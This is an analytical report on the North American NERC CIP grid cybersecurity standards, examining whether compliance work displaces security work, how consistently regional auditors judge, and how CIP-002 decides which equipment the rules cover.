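NERC is considering a parallel "100-series" of standards that set objectives, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). A company could choose, for each system, whether to follow the old standards or the new ones. NERC hopes to finish the project by the end of 2027.

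Utility staff also want auditors to use more judgement. Ten of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed wanted enforcement to be based on a company's overall security, with tolerance for small lapses, and fourteen wanted fewer audits for companies with good records.

Exercises and outside reviews could test parts of a utility's security that a check of its documents cannot. Ball described workshops on physical attacks in which utilities start from a realistic attacker, decide which consequences they could not accept, and work out the upgrades that would prevent them. Artz described reviews in which security staff from one utility examine another's defences. Both presented these activities as voluntary additions to the standards. If they became part of an audit, a company that expected a penalty might show its visitors less.

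Alrich has acknowledged difficulties with his own proposal. In *Two Lessons from CIP-014* (2017), he predicted that auditors would be unable to find a company in violation of CIP-013's main requirements unless it had done almost nothing, and could otherwise only record an "area of concern". Alrich (2017) also saw a problem in the rule that auditors must stay independent and so cannot advise a company in advance. A company can read a 35-day deadline for itself, but it may not learn until the audit whether its plan meets an objective. The first draft of CIP-013 won only 10% of the vote, partly because many compliance staff at utilities did not trust auditors to judge open-ended requirements.

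### The points in dispute

The disagreements come down to six questions that evidence could help to answer.

- Does compliance work displace security work? Staff who prepare for audits often think so. But if a company would have done little about security without the audit, it had little to displace.
- Do auditors judge alike? Any inconsistency would matter more under standards that set objectives, because the auditor would have more to decide.
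- Does the scope of the rules match the routes an attacker would take? Weiss and Alrich both see a gap at distribution, and Weiss sees others at sensors and serial links.
- Do violations come to light, and do they cost a company anything? Public Citizen distrusts self-reporting. Alrich thinks a company that hides a violation is risking a worse penalty, which is true only if auditors are likely to find it.
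- Does withholding the names of violators protect the grid, or mainly the companies?
- What do intrusions and incident counts show? Ball can point to a grid that no cyberattack has yet blacked out. But Artz told the same hearing that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into several American infrastructure providers, with the aim of disrupting their operations. An intruder who is waiting for the right moment does not cause an outage, so a count of outages would miss him.

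## Whether compliance work displaces or improves security work

Alrich (2017) used a thought experiment to explain how compliance could displace security work. A utility with no CIP rules to follow ranks the threats it faces by impact, works out what each would cost to address, and goes down the list until the year's budget runs out. That budget includes all the money it used to spend on compliance. When the rules return, the utility also has to spend money on addressing a new set of compliance risks, so it doesn't get as far down the list.

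The experiment assumes that the utility would keep the compliance money if the rules vanished, but a board that approved the money because of the rules might well take it back. Suppose a utility spent $1 million a year on security before the rules and now spends $1.6 million, including $300,000 on evidence that protects nothing. That leaves $1.3 million for protection, more than before. If the board had raised the budget only to $1.2 million, the same spending on evidence would leave $900,000, and the rules would have displaced security work. The effect therefore depends on how much the rules enlarge the budget, how much of the budget goes to evidence alone, and whether the rules direct the rest to the right things.

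### What practitioners report

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Sahin and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners in the United States for about an hour each between May and July 2024. They recruited them through LinkedIn, email groups and personal contacts. The practitioners had an average of 15 years' experience with the standards. Nineteen had implemented them, eleven had helped draft them, ten had worked as consultants and eight as auditors. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and agreed closely, and no new themes appeared after the 14th interview.

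The researchers call their findings illustrative rather than representative, and warn that the views of implementers may dominate. They also asked about challenges and improvements at every stage, which made complaints likely, although some participants said they had none. A count such as "16 of 22" therefore shows that a complaint is common among experienced people who volunteered to talk, but it doesn't estimate the share of utilities with the problem.

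All 22 people who valued the baseline also said that preparing for an audit takes a lot of time. Sixteen said that some utilities pull staff from other duties to do it, and ten said the effort outweighs its security value. The other twelve may not have disagreed, because the researchers report only who raised each point.

One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly one person's working year. The consultant did not give the company's size, so it is hard to say how heavy the burden was. A utility with fifty security staff could absorb that work, but at a utility with two, it would take up half their time for a year.

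Some of the complaints are also evidence that the rules increase security spending. Eighteen participants said utilities lacked the money or staff to implement the standards, and one, who had worked both as an auditor and at a utility, explained why new requirements take years to meet: "We have to buy new tools, install new tools". A utility that has to buy security tools because of a rule may end up better protected than one that never bought them.

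A requirement can also prevent utilities from using a better security measure, even when complying takes little time. CIP-007 requires passwords of at least eight characters with at least three types of character, such as capitals, digits and symbols. Security specialists now tend to prefer long passphrases made of ordinary words, and one participant complained that the standards do not allow them. Sixteen participants warned that detailed rules become insecure if nobody updates them.

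In a notice about the paperwork the standards create, FERC (2026) calls them "objective-based" and says companies can choose how to comply. But 19 of the 22 practitioners considered most of the standards very prescriptive. FERC's description fits CIP-013, which covers suppliers, much better than it fits a rule that sets a minimum password length.

### When 99.9% is a failing mark

Fourteen participants said the standards allow no deficiency. One of them, who had implemented and drafted standards, said that "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant."

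Suppose a utility checks each of 1,000 devices for new patches every 35 days, or about 10,400 checks a year. If it completes 99.9% of them on time, it still misses about 10, and each miss is a potential violation that it has to document and report. Its chance of missing none all year is 0.999^10,400, or about 1 in 33,000. To have even a 50% chance of a clean year, it would have to miss no more than about one check in 15,000.

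This arithmetic treats every device as a separate check and every miss as independent. A utility can make fewer checks by tracking patches by vendor. With a 99.9% success rate per check, a utility with 40 patch sources would have a 29% chance of completing the 1,240 or so checks in an audit period without a miss. Misses also tend to come in groups, because one forgotten vendor can leave a hundred devices unchecked.

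Cutting missed checks from ten to one may take a lot of work, such as second reviews and automatic reminders, and may add little security if the missed checks were only a few days late. Those hours would probably do more good if spent on a serious weakness that no rule covers. Thirteen participants wanted longer deadlines for tasks such as patching and log reviews. Still, the utility in this example completed about 10,390 checks on time, and some utilities might have done far fewer without the rule. The case for displacement is therefore much weaker for the programme as a whole than for the last few checks.

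### How a compliant utility can stay exposed

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues assumed that an organisation follows a standard to the letter and does nothing more, and looked for what could still go wrong. Six researchers shared the line-by-line reading of three documents: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax information, the payment card industry's security standard, and CIP-007-6, the 2014 version of the system security standard. They kept an issue only if everyone who had read that document agreed on it.

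They found 148 issues and asked four outside experts to assess 49 of them. The experts confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. They considered another ten plausible and rejected three.

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues experts assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
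| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CIP-007-6 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Only one of the 36 confirmed issues concerns the grid, so the study's headline figure is weak evidence about CIP. The researchers judged CIP-007-6 the strongest of the three standards. It has the fewest issues, 21, but is also by far the shortest. Per control, it has about as many issues as the tax rules and five times as many as the card standard. However, controls differ in size, and only one of the CIP-007-6 issues would directly enable a data breach or a compromise of sensitive information, compared with 37 in the tax rules.

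The confirmed issue concerns logs, the records of what happened on a device. CIP-007-6 required companies to keep them for 90 days. Suppose a utility complies by keeping its logs for exactly 90 days, and on June 1 it discovers an intruder who entered on January 1. It would have deleted the record of his entry about two months earlier, so its investigators might never learn how he got in or which other machines he reached.

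The expert who confirmed this had assessed grid security for 20 years and helped write many of the CIP standards. He explained that most devices have little room for logs. Most owners were also unwilling to collect the logs on a separate system, because it would be another device that an attacker could exploit or that could lead to a fine. Here the rules seem to discourage a useful security measure without requiring anyone to spend time on paperwork. He also thought that companies might avoid extra precautions for fear of discovering violations.

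Old equipment creates another gap. CIP-007-6 required people to log in to devices "where technically feasible", so a controller that cannot require a password could stay in service. The researchers also thought a utility could avoid patching a device altogether if it had no source of patches for it. The expert rejected this, because a utility must identify a source for each item or prove that none exists any longer. But he agreed that once a vendor stops supporting a device, it will probably remain vulnerable to every flaw published afterward.

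The researchers gave their highest risk rating to the lack of any requirement for a representative test environment, where a utility could try patches before installing them on live equipment. The expert considered this plausible but had not seen it cause a problem. CIP-010 covers part of the gap. A participant in the study by Sahin and colleagues described having to test security controls after every change to a device.

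Other CIP standards help protect the same systems as CIP-007-6, so reading CIP-007-6 on its own is likely to make utilities look more exposed than they are. The expert rated the issues as less likely to cause harm for this reason. However, he had audited facilities that did what the standards required and nothing more.

### Studies that find benefits

For the doctoral thesis *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards*, Ladendorff (2014) interviewed experts in implementing the standards, including people who worked directly or indirectly for power companies. The interviews indicated that the standards had made the grid more reliable, which is the thesis's main finding, although Weiss used the thesis to attack the standards. The interviews also indicated that companies cared more about compliance than about securing their equipment,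 and that some had removed equipment to avoid the cost of complying.

These findings are compatible, because a company can protect its control centre better than before and still put the audit first. But Ladendorff collected opinions about reliability, not outage records or measurements of security, and people who implement standards for a living may be inclined to think that the standards work. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, similarly notes that people had assumed the standards made the grid more secure, and that it was unclear whether they had data or "only speculation".

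Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton published another favourable study in *Science and Public Policy* in 2019. Their research was part of a Stanford project described in CISAC's *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*. The Department of Homeland Security funded the project, which aimed to study both good and bad effects of the standards on utilities. Its researchers sought technical experts, compliance officers and regulators, inside and outside the United States, for confidential interviews and surveys.

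According to Sahin and colleagues' summary, the 2019 study found that the standards had reduced many cyber risks, made the grid better prepared and provided baseline security. Clark-Ginsberg was more cautious in *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, a talk about the research, saying that regulations are imperfect but "may offer a vehicle for improving the way risks are managed". The project included regulators as well as the people they regulate, which is an advantage over asking utilities alone. But the participants were volunteers, and the findings rest on what they said about the rules' effects, not on tests of utilities' defences.

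Compliance work may improve cooperation within a utility, which a count of hours would not measure. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a paper on how regulators and industry build expertise together, starts from the fact that the knowledge needed to regulate an industry often exists only inside it. Sahin and colleagues report that researchers found regulators and companies worked out how to implement CIP together, and that this helped to bring office IT staff and the engineers who run control systems closer. Some of the audit evidence is also useful for security. A list of every device in a control centre takes time to compile, but it shows defenders what they have to protect.

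### What the hours and budgets show

FERC estimated in June 2026 that the CIP standards create 683,088 hours of paperwork a year for US companies, costing $52.8 million. That is the work of roughly 330 full-time employees, or about 460 hours for each of the 1,492 US companies on NERC's register. About a third of the hours are one-off work on recently revised standards.

Hours per company vary widely around the average. FERC counts only two hours for many companies, to deal with a change in how they classify their systems. For nine core standards, including those on patching, access and physical security, it counts 2,400 hours for each of 100 companies, close to the 2,000 hours the consultant described.

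The total may well be too low. FERC counts 100 companies for the core standards but 400 for the supplier standard. It also labels the responses for the core standards "per standard" but adds their hours to the total only once. If the label is right, those standards alone would account for about 2.2 million hours. FERC asked for comments on its estimates and received none in the first round, which is a little surprising because utility staff complain so much about paperwork, though few people may read such notices.

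These hours cover paperwork but not spending on security itself. They do not show whether a utility's security budget grew when the rules arrived, or who would otherwise have done the work. The evidence on budgets is thinner. Evelyn, of the company Force 5, told Utility Dive in 2020 that many utilities had "significantly increased their annual NERC budgets", but gave no figures. If that is right, at least some of the compliance money was new rather than taken from existing security work.

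Small companies may have less room to increase spending. When NERC sought comments in 2012 on how to weigh the costs of new standards, a group representing small rural cooperatives wrote that a modest cost for a large company could overburden a small one. It also pointed out that NERC's proposed questions to companies did not cover the cost of monitoring and enforcing the standards.

Audit preparation is a burden in other sectors too. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had put 10% of its workforce on compliance alone. At New York City's cyber command, which defends the city's agencies, the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a single tax-information audit. The CIP expert said that power companies often spend a year preparing. These figures don't measure how much security work people left undone.

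### Comparing companies with and without the rules

*An Improvised Patchwork* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) compares several critical infrastructure sectors, drawing on interviews with more than 40 people, including policymakers. It identifies regulatory pressure as one of the two main predictors of whether cybersecurity policy succeeded. This supports the view that mandatory rules bring some improvement. But banks, pipelines and power companies differ in many ways besides regulation, including the attackers they face, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

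Other cross-sector evidence is mostly argument. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* blames decades of purely voluntary policy for leaving important systems "woefully and perennially vulnerable". ThreatBeat's *Welcome to the sandbox* describes a 2023 federal consultation that drew 86 responses from 11 sectors, and lists the damage poorly coordinated rules do to cybersecurity among its themes. Both could be right, since a sector can suffer from having no rules or from having several that overlap.

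A better test would compare similar equipment that the rules will and won't cover, before and after they take effect. Suppose researchers hire the same team to attempt controlled break-ins at 100 small solar plants about to come under the CIP standards and at 100 slightly smaller plants that will stay outside them. At first, each group stops 40 of the 100 attempts. Two years later, the newly regulated plants stop 65 and the others stop 50. The regulated plants improved by 25 points, but the others improved by 10 without the rules, so the best estimate of the rules' effect is 15 points.

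The researchers would also need to record how staff spent their time. If the regulated plants spent fewer hours on defence than the others and stopped fewer attempts, that would be strong evidence of displacement. If they spent fewer hours but stopped more attempts, the rules would have directed their effort better. Ladendorff, Sahin and colleagues, and Atkins and Lawson relied on interviews, and Stevens and colleagues on the text of the standards and expert opinion. None of these studies made this kind of comparison.

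Many small solar and battery plants had to comply from May 2026, so researchers who had not measured their security by then have no baseline. The new duties for low-impact systems in CIP-003-11 offer another chance if researchers take the first measurements early enough. They would have to watch for companies that remove equipment to stay outside the rules, a practice Ladendorff's interviewees described. They should also avoid comparing two plants that share a security team, because the rules at one could change the work at the other.

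Researchers could also compare the two sides of a utility that runs both transmission and local distribution, because CIP covers only the transmission side. The effects of sharing staff between them would be part of what the researchers were studying. If the utility moved people from distribution to prepare compliance evidence for transmission, its transmission network could become more secure while its distribution network became less secure, and a study of transmission alone would record only the improvement.

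Either study would need the utilities' cooperation, and a break-in test could reveal CIP violations as well as security weaknesses. Few utilities would volunteer unless NERC and FERC agreed not to use the results against them.

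## Whether auditors judge alike

The six Regional Entities audit against the same standards. NERC's *Our Commitment* defines consistency as using the same methods everywhere and reaching fair and unbiased outcomes, so the regions need not "produce identical outcomes" in the same circumstances. Audits could therefore be consistent under NERC's definition even if a utility failed in one region on evidence that would have passed in another.

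No one appears to have published a test in which several audit teams judged the same files. The evidence that findings differ comes from practitioners' accounts and a few disputes. Practitioners attribute the differences to undefined words, requirements that set an objective without a method, gaps in auditors' knowledge, and differences between the regions.

### The word "programmable"

Most CIP requirements apply to "Cyber Assets" or to groups of them. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) currently defines Cyber Assets as programmable electronic devices, including their hardware, software and data, but NERC has never defined "programmable". If a device is not programmable, a company does not have to patch it, record its settings or control who logs in to it.

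The phrase is older than the standards. *Definitions matter* (2017), a blog post calling for a clearer definition, points to similar wording in section 215. FERC used the phrase when it proposed to approve the first eight CIP standards. According to Alrich (2015), the team that drafted version 5 never defined it either, although much of that version depends on it.

One engineer might call a substation meter programmable because it runs a program, while another might disagree because the manufacturer burned that program onto a chip and nobody at the utility can change it. If the utility leaves 300 such meters off its inventory, an auditor who considers them programmable and thinks they could affect the grid within 15 minutes could find that all 300 lack the required protection.

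An auditor who wrote to Alrich (2015) argued that the patching rule covers firmware, the software built into a device, until FERC approves a definition that excludes it. This makes sense for security, since attackers can exploit flaws in firmware too. But it resolves the uncertainty in the auditor's favour, and a utility that reads the rule more narrowly has no official definition to cite.

NERC tried to explain the phrase in a memorandum in April 2015. At two industry meetings Alrich described, this memorandum caused more concern than any of the five others NERC issued that month, because people thought they had to follow it even though no industry ballot had approved it. Alrich (2017) later argued that only a definition the industry had voted into NERC's glossary would give certainty, because companies and auditors would then have to use the same meaning.

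A ballot needs a two-thirds majority to pass, according to NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025). Companies voting on a definition of "programmable" would be deciding how many of their own devices the rules cover, which may help explain why the word is still undefined. Fear of penalties also slows drafting. One person told Sahin and colleagues that technical staff can be happy with a draft and then "you got a lawyer arguing over a single word".

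The drafters left the meaning of "programmable" unsettled when they revised the definition of Cyber Asset to allow for virtualization. NERC's *CIP Definitions and Exemptions Technical Rationale* (2024) explains why they excluded shared hardware that runs several virtual machines, but the new definition still begins with "programmable electronic devices". According to Alrich's *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, the proposed 100-series standards would drop the term Cyber Asset and refer to "cyber services or systems". Auditors would then have to agree on what counts as a cyber service instead of what counts as programmable.

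SANS, a security training company, describes a utility that passes a mock audit, then spends hours debating the term "programmable electronic device" with the real auditors, who think it has missed some of its equipment. The writer, who was FERC's technical lead for version 5 of the CIP standards, says such stories are not uncommon. The page advertises a course and does not name the utility, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

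Six of the 22 practitioners in the interview study similarly said that vague wording had confused the industry. One said "the entire industry" argues about what "programmable" means. He also expected trouble over what counts as an "attempt" to compromise a system and what makes network traffic "anomalous". Another complained that the definition of a cyber asset is about a page long. The glossary entry is a single sentence, so he may have meant the guidance and related definitions needed to apply it.

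### Fixed rules and open objectives

Two auditors who read the same password settings will almost certainly agree on whether they meet CIP-007's minimum of eight characters and three character types. "Password1" would pass, but a passphrase of five random lower-case words would fail because it has too few character types. Five words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 allow about 4,700 times as many combinations as eight random characters from an ordinary keyboard.

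The auditors would therefore agree with each other and reject the stronger password. Even an auditor who knows the rule is out of date has to apply it. One interviewee told Sahin and colleagues that a new standard can take two to four years to come into force, so auditors may keep enforcing a security measure for years after specialists have abandoned it.

CIP-013, the supplier standard, has the opposite weakness. It leaves so much of the method to the utility that two auditors could defend different findings on the same plan. Suppose a utility's plan is to send every supplier a security questionnaire and file the answers. One auditor might accept this because the utility wrote a plan and followed it. Another might ask how the utility knows the answers are true, and decide that it has not really assessed the risk.

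Alrich expected auditors to prove few violations of CIP-013, but six interviewees worried more about arguments. They said that people interpret standards of this kind differently, which makes audits more complex and exhausting. One described a "very long, drawn-out process" in which auditors tell a utility that it has misread the standard. Both problems could occur under the same rule, because a lenient auditor may let a weak plan pass and a strict one may argue with a utility for weeks over a finding that enforcement staff later drop.

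Seventeen of the 22 said that newer standards tend to set outcomes, so these disagreements may become more common. Eight thought utilities and auditors needed prescriptive rules to understand the requirements correctly.

Sahin and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Each standard would set a binding objective and list optional steps for meeting it, and auditors would accept any other method that worked equally well. That could suit both small and large utilities, but the optional steps may become mandatory in practice. Utilities feared that NERC's 2015 memorandums were mandatory, and SANS describes auditors who quote non-mandatory guidance during audits. An auditor who is unsure about an unusual method may find it safer to ask why the utility did not follow the listed steps.

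### What auditors know

Twenty of the 22 interviewees said it was very important for auditors to know the field, including how electric systems operate and how to secure both office and control-system computers. Sixteen said that some auditors come from office IT and lack essential knowledge of operational technology. One utility employee said these auditors think that "because they know a firewall, they understand ICS" (industrial control systems). Utilities have to spend part of the audit teaching them.

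At least two of the 16 participants who made this complaint had worked as auditors themselves, because only 14 of the 22 people in the study never had. But seven of the eight former or current auditors had also implemented the standards, and nobody in the study had worked only as an auditor, so a career auditor might have described the same meetings differently.

This gap matters more as audits become more risk-based. Twelve interviewees saw promise in risk-based audits, but six expected difficulties. One interviewee who had worked both as an auditor and at a utility said that auditors from outside the industry cannot tell whether a company is right to call a risk negligible. Since the company has a reason to call it negligible, an auditor who cannot check may reject a good explanation or accept a bad one.

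Four people said that auditors who focus on finding violations discourage utilities from talking openly. A consultant called this a "gotcha game" over technicalities of wording, and said it makes people want to hide what they are doing. Another consultant said some auditors look for anything they can find, while others work with the utility on solutions. This is the study's most direct testimony that auditors differ in approach, but it doesn't show that they reach different findings.

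There is also a case for the stricter auditors. Finding violations is part of their job, and some utilities coach staff to say as little as possible. A friendly auditor who accepts the utility's account may miss an open connection to a control centre. Auditors also have to apply the standards as written. If they excuse a late patch check at one utility because its security is otherwise good, they will have to explain why they penalised another for the same lapse.

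The former auditor who wanted more fines also defended prescriptive rules. He told Sahin and colleagues that judgements become subjective without them, and added, "If we go to court, we already lost." He did not make clear who "we" were. He may have meant that an auditor's subjective finding would not survive a legal challenge, or that a utility has already lost once it has to sue its regulator. A clear rule would help in either case, because both sides could predict the result.

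Recruiting more experienced auditors can create conflicts of interest, because the people who know the rules and the equipment best have often helped write the rules or worked for the companies being audited. One interviewee, who had been vice chair of a drafting team before he became an auditor, said he could not write the standards and then audit companies against them.

### Differences between regions

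In its *Regional Program Information Background*, NERC acknowledges that its rules give the regions some flexibility in designing their procedures. It thinks the resulting differences should not materially affect its programmes, but accepts that they may be a concern for companies that operate in several regions.

NERC's *R1 Harmonization* lists differences in how regions handled violations, which NERC meant to remove by moving every region onto shared software called Align. One difference was in self-logging, which lets qualifying companies keep a list of minor violations instead of reporting each one separately. Some regions allowed this for every standard and others only for selected standards, so two companies with the same lapse could have had to report it differently.

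Regions have also disagreed about what a standard means. Alrich (2015) describes an email to companies in New England about a criterion for rating power plant equipment. According to the email, NPCC expected plants to protect, as medium impact, the equipment that reports the status of a generator's voltage controls to the grid operator, but did not give the whole plant that rating. A NERC staff member, another utility and Alrich had understood the criterion differently at a meeting in WECC's territory.

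Protecting a whole plant could cost a company much more than protecting one set of equipment. However, the case is more than ten years old, and the email described a region's expectations, not an audit finding. It shows that regions could read a criterion differently, but not how often they do so now.

### Attempts to make audits consistent

NERC can endorse guidance that companies write on how to comply, and it publishes separate "Practice Guides" for auditors. Only the standards bind companies, and a chart in ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) shows how the other documents relate to them. Sahin and colleagues note that NERC's guidance is infrequent and lacks formal standing, so a utility that follows it has a good argument in an audit but no guarantee that the auditor will accept it.

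Auditors share a manual for monitoring and enforcement as well as the common evidence spreadsheet. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026) links to the manual's eighth version. The manual and spreadsheet should reduce differences in what auditors ask for, but each team still has to decide whether the answers are good enough.

NERC trains regional staff together. More than 260 attended a workshop in April 2025, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025), and had to pass assessments to get credit. The case studies covered subjects such as registration, risk and enforcement. Another 21 people took courses for audit team members, team leaders and investigators in May. NERC does not mention any teaching on how control systems work, the gap the interviewees complained about most.

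Companies that operate in several regions can ask for coordinated oversight through a programme for "Multi-Region Registered Entities", according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter November 2023* (2023). ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter December 2024* (2024) reports that since late 2024, applicants have had to attest that they understand their role in the programme. Coordination should make it less likely that one company receives conflicting findings from two regions, but it does not prevent inconsistent findings between separate companies in different regions.

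A company that thinks one region is acting inconsistently with the others can report it through NERC's Consistency Reporting Tool, which dates from 2017, according to NERC's *ERO Enterprise Program Alignment Efforts* (2017). Reports can be anonymous, according to NERC's *ERO Enterprise Program Alignment Process*. NERC screens each report, analyses it with the regions and a stakeholder committee, and publishes its recommendations. It encourages companies to raise the problem with their own region first, which some may hesitate to do because that region audits them. A utility that operates in only one region may also never learn that another region accepted the same evidence.

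FERC has pressed NERC on consistency more than once. In January 2020 it ordered NERC to provide more information on how it oversees the regions' compliance work, according to FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021). In December 2024 it told NERC to develop measures of, among other things, the "implementation and consistency" of risk-based monitoring.

NERC responded in June 2025 with four measures that track whether a region assesses a company's risk before an audit, whether it does so for newly registered companies, how often audits include the year's priority requirements, and whether auditors review internal controls. A region could score perfectly on all four even if its auditors reached different findings from auditors in other regions. NERC will report the results in its next performance assessment, due in 2029.

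Texas RE has spent two years working with WECC, FERC and others to make the regions' assessments of internal controls more consistent, according to GridMonitor's *12/10/2025 Member Representatives Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), a vendor's notes on a NERC committee meeting. The project suggests that the regions see a problem with how they judge controls, but the notes don't include a measure of how much their assessments differed.

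NERC's most relevant check is a review of a sample of audits that the regions began in 2024. Its staff asked, among other things, whether "another party could reasonably reach the same conclusions". In August 2025, some final reports were still pending. NERC said its efforts to align the regions had succeeded, but gave no figures. It was also checking findings from 2025 audits, but only those on cold weather and physical security.

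Asking whether someone else could reasonably agree with an auditor is a weak test, because two auditors can reach opposite conclusions that are both reasonable. A stricter test would have a second team judge the same evidence without knowing what the first had found. Even then, the overall rate of agreement could mislead. Suppose each team judges the same 100 requirements and finds ten violations, but only five of the violations are the same. The teams would agree on 90 of the 100 requirements, but they would agree on about 82 if each had picked its ten violations at random. Each team would also have passed the utility on half of the requirements that the other team found it had violated.

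## Which equipment the rules cover

Auditors can judge only the equipment that the rules cover. Each company uses CIP-002 to identify that equipment, and auditors check the result. An error here can matter more than a missed patch, because a system rated too low may go without many protections while the company's records look complete.

### How CIP-002 sorts equipment

The company first lists its control centres, substations, power plants and certain other facilities, then looks in each for "BES Cyber Assets". These are programmable electronic devices whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm equipment that the grid relies on. To meet the 15-minute test, the harm must occur within 15 minutes of the moment when the device should have acted, or acted wrongly.

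A relay that opens a circuit breaker during a fault meets the test easily. A computer that forecasts next month's demand probably doesn't, because its owner would have time to replace it. A company cannot exempt a device just because it has a spare. If two identical servers run a control room and either could do the job alone, both count, which is sensible because an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the other. Companies have sometimes considered only what would happen if a device stopped working. FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) lists staff's 2021 advice to consider misuse and degradation too.

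The company then groups these devices into BES Cyber Systems and compares each system with the criteria for high and medium impact. Any system that meets neither set is low impact.

| Rating | Typical equipment | Some of what the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The largest control centres | Check for patches every 35 days; assess vulnerabilities every 15 months, and actively probe for them every 36 months where feasible |
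| Medium | Smaller control centres, ultra-high-voltage transmission, large substations and power plants | Check for patches every 35 days; assess vulnerabilities every 15 months, if only on paper |
| Low | Everything else that meets the 15-minute test | Control physical and electronic access, plan for incidents, manage temporary equipment such as USB sticks |

Most CIP requirements apply to high-impact and medium-impact systems, as FERC explained in a 2026 notice. CIP-003 includes a requirement for technical controls that applies only to low-impact systems. A company only has to list the sites that contain low-impact systems, not the systems themselves, so auditors may have no inventory of devices to sample.

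Some devices that don't meet the 15-minute test are still covered because of where they are connected. A printer on the same protected network as a high-impact system is also rated high, since an intruder could use it to reach that system.

The rules put a firewall at the edge of a protected network in a separate category, which is exempt from some of the protections required for the systems behind it. In 2024 FERC described advanced firewalls whose failure could block traffic that operators need and so harm the grid within 15 minutes. The companies had categorized these firewalls correctly, so FERC could only suggest extra protections.

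### From company judgement to fixed thresholds

The first mandatory standards left most of this sorting to the companies. Each used its own risk-based method to name "critical assets", such as important substations, and then named the computers essential to them. A company that named none was exempt from most of the other requirements. FERC recognised this problem when it approved the standards, and it told NERC to add an outside review of the lists. In a letter that a campaign group reposted as Secure the Grid's *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* (2009), FERC wrote that the standards allowed companies "significant discretion".

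On April 7, 2009, Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about how few assets companies were naming as critical. His letter, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), gave the results of a survey in which companies certified their own compliance for the second half of 2008. Only 31% had named at least one critical asset, and 23% had named at least one critical computer. The share that had named a critical asset was 29% among owners and operators of power plants and just under 63% among transmission owners.

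Dale Peterson's *Assante Throws Down the Gauntlet on CIP 002* (2009), a security blogger's reaction on the same day, doubted that anyone could justify numbers that low. Assante was more careful about the 31%, because most registered companies were small and he did not expect them to own equipment of the highest priority. The survey also counted companies rather than equipment, so the 31% might have owned most of the grid's capacity. The transmission figure is harder to explain away, because more than a third of the companies that owned high-voltage lines and substations considered none of that equipment critical.

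Assante thought some companies had reasoned like engineers planning for accidents. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its most important single component, so a company could look at one substation and conclude that the grid would manage without it. But an intruder could manipulate every device in that substation, or in several substations, at once. Assante also suspected that companies had assumed nothing was critical and then added items to their list of critical equipment. He suggested that they start with everything on the list and remove only what they could show was not critical.

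NERC later replaced the companies' own methods with fixed criteria, which it called "bright-line criteria" (NERC, 2011). It asked FERC to approve them as part of version 4 on February 10, 2011, according to FERC's *Proposed Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards, Version 4* (2011). Version 5 kept fixed criteria and added the three impact levels. Fixed criteria leave auditors less to disagree about, but they also let a company see exactly how to stay below the threshold.

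### Adding up to 1,500 megawatts

Under criterion 2.11 of CIP-002-5.1a, the version FERC's recent audits used, a control centre is medium impact if the power plants it operates had a combined capability of at least 1,500 megawatts in a single interconnection over the previous 12 calendar months. An interconnection is one of the few large grids in which all the generators run in step, such as the one that serves most of Texas. The total uses each plant's highest rated capability, so a solar farm counts in full even though it produces nothing at night.

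For example, a control centre might run 900 megawatts of gas plants in the Texas interconnection and 800 megawatts of wind farms in the eastern one. It would be low impact under this criterion because neither interconnection's total reaches 1,500 megawatts, even though the combined total is 1,700. If the company added a 700-megawatt plant in the east, the eastern total would reach exactly 1,500 and the control centre would become medium impact.

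The criterion does not require the plants to belong to the bulk electric system, and FERC also counts small units on local distribution networks. In fiscal 2025, its auditors found that some companies had left these units out of the sum. They also encountered operators with more than 500 small units in one interconnection and a combined capability of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, an average of about 3.4 each. FERC uses these operators to illustrate the risk but does not say outright that they had left their units out.

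The unit matters because a megavolt-ampere equals a megawatt only if a generator delivers all its capacity as usable power. At 90%, 1,700 megavolt-amperes would be 1,530 megawatts, which is above the threshold, but at 85% it would be 1,445 megawatts, which is below it. FERC describes the figure as "Real Power capability", which is normally given in megawatts, so it may have written the wrong unit.

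Counting the small units raises the control centre's rating, but the units themselves remain outside the CIP standards. A company that runs only small units on distribution networks may avoid even the higher rating. FERC's auditors applied a definition of a control centre that covers facilities whose staff monitor and control the bulk electric system, so a company could perhaps control 5,000 megawatts of home batteries without having a control centre under that definition.

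FERC told companies in 2017 to count all the generation they own, including generation outside the bulk electric system. Companies were still getting this wrong eight years later, although the criterion requires only simple arithmetic.

### Several operators in one control room

The 2026 audits found a similar error spread across several companies. In two arrangements that Ampyx Cyber describes, an unregistered parent company or a shared contractor ran plants for several registered operators from one control centre. Together, the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator rated its own systems low, and none had a process that accounted for the total.

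A single contractor might control 600 megawatts for each of four operators in the same interconnection, all from one room. Each operator would compare its own 600 megawatts with the 1,500-megawatt threshold and record a low rating, but an intruder who took over the contractor's servers could shut down all 2,400 megawatts. An auditor who looked at one operator's figures would find nothing wrong unless she asked who else the contractor works for.

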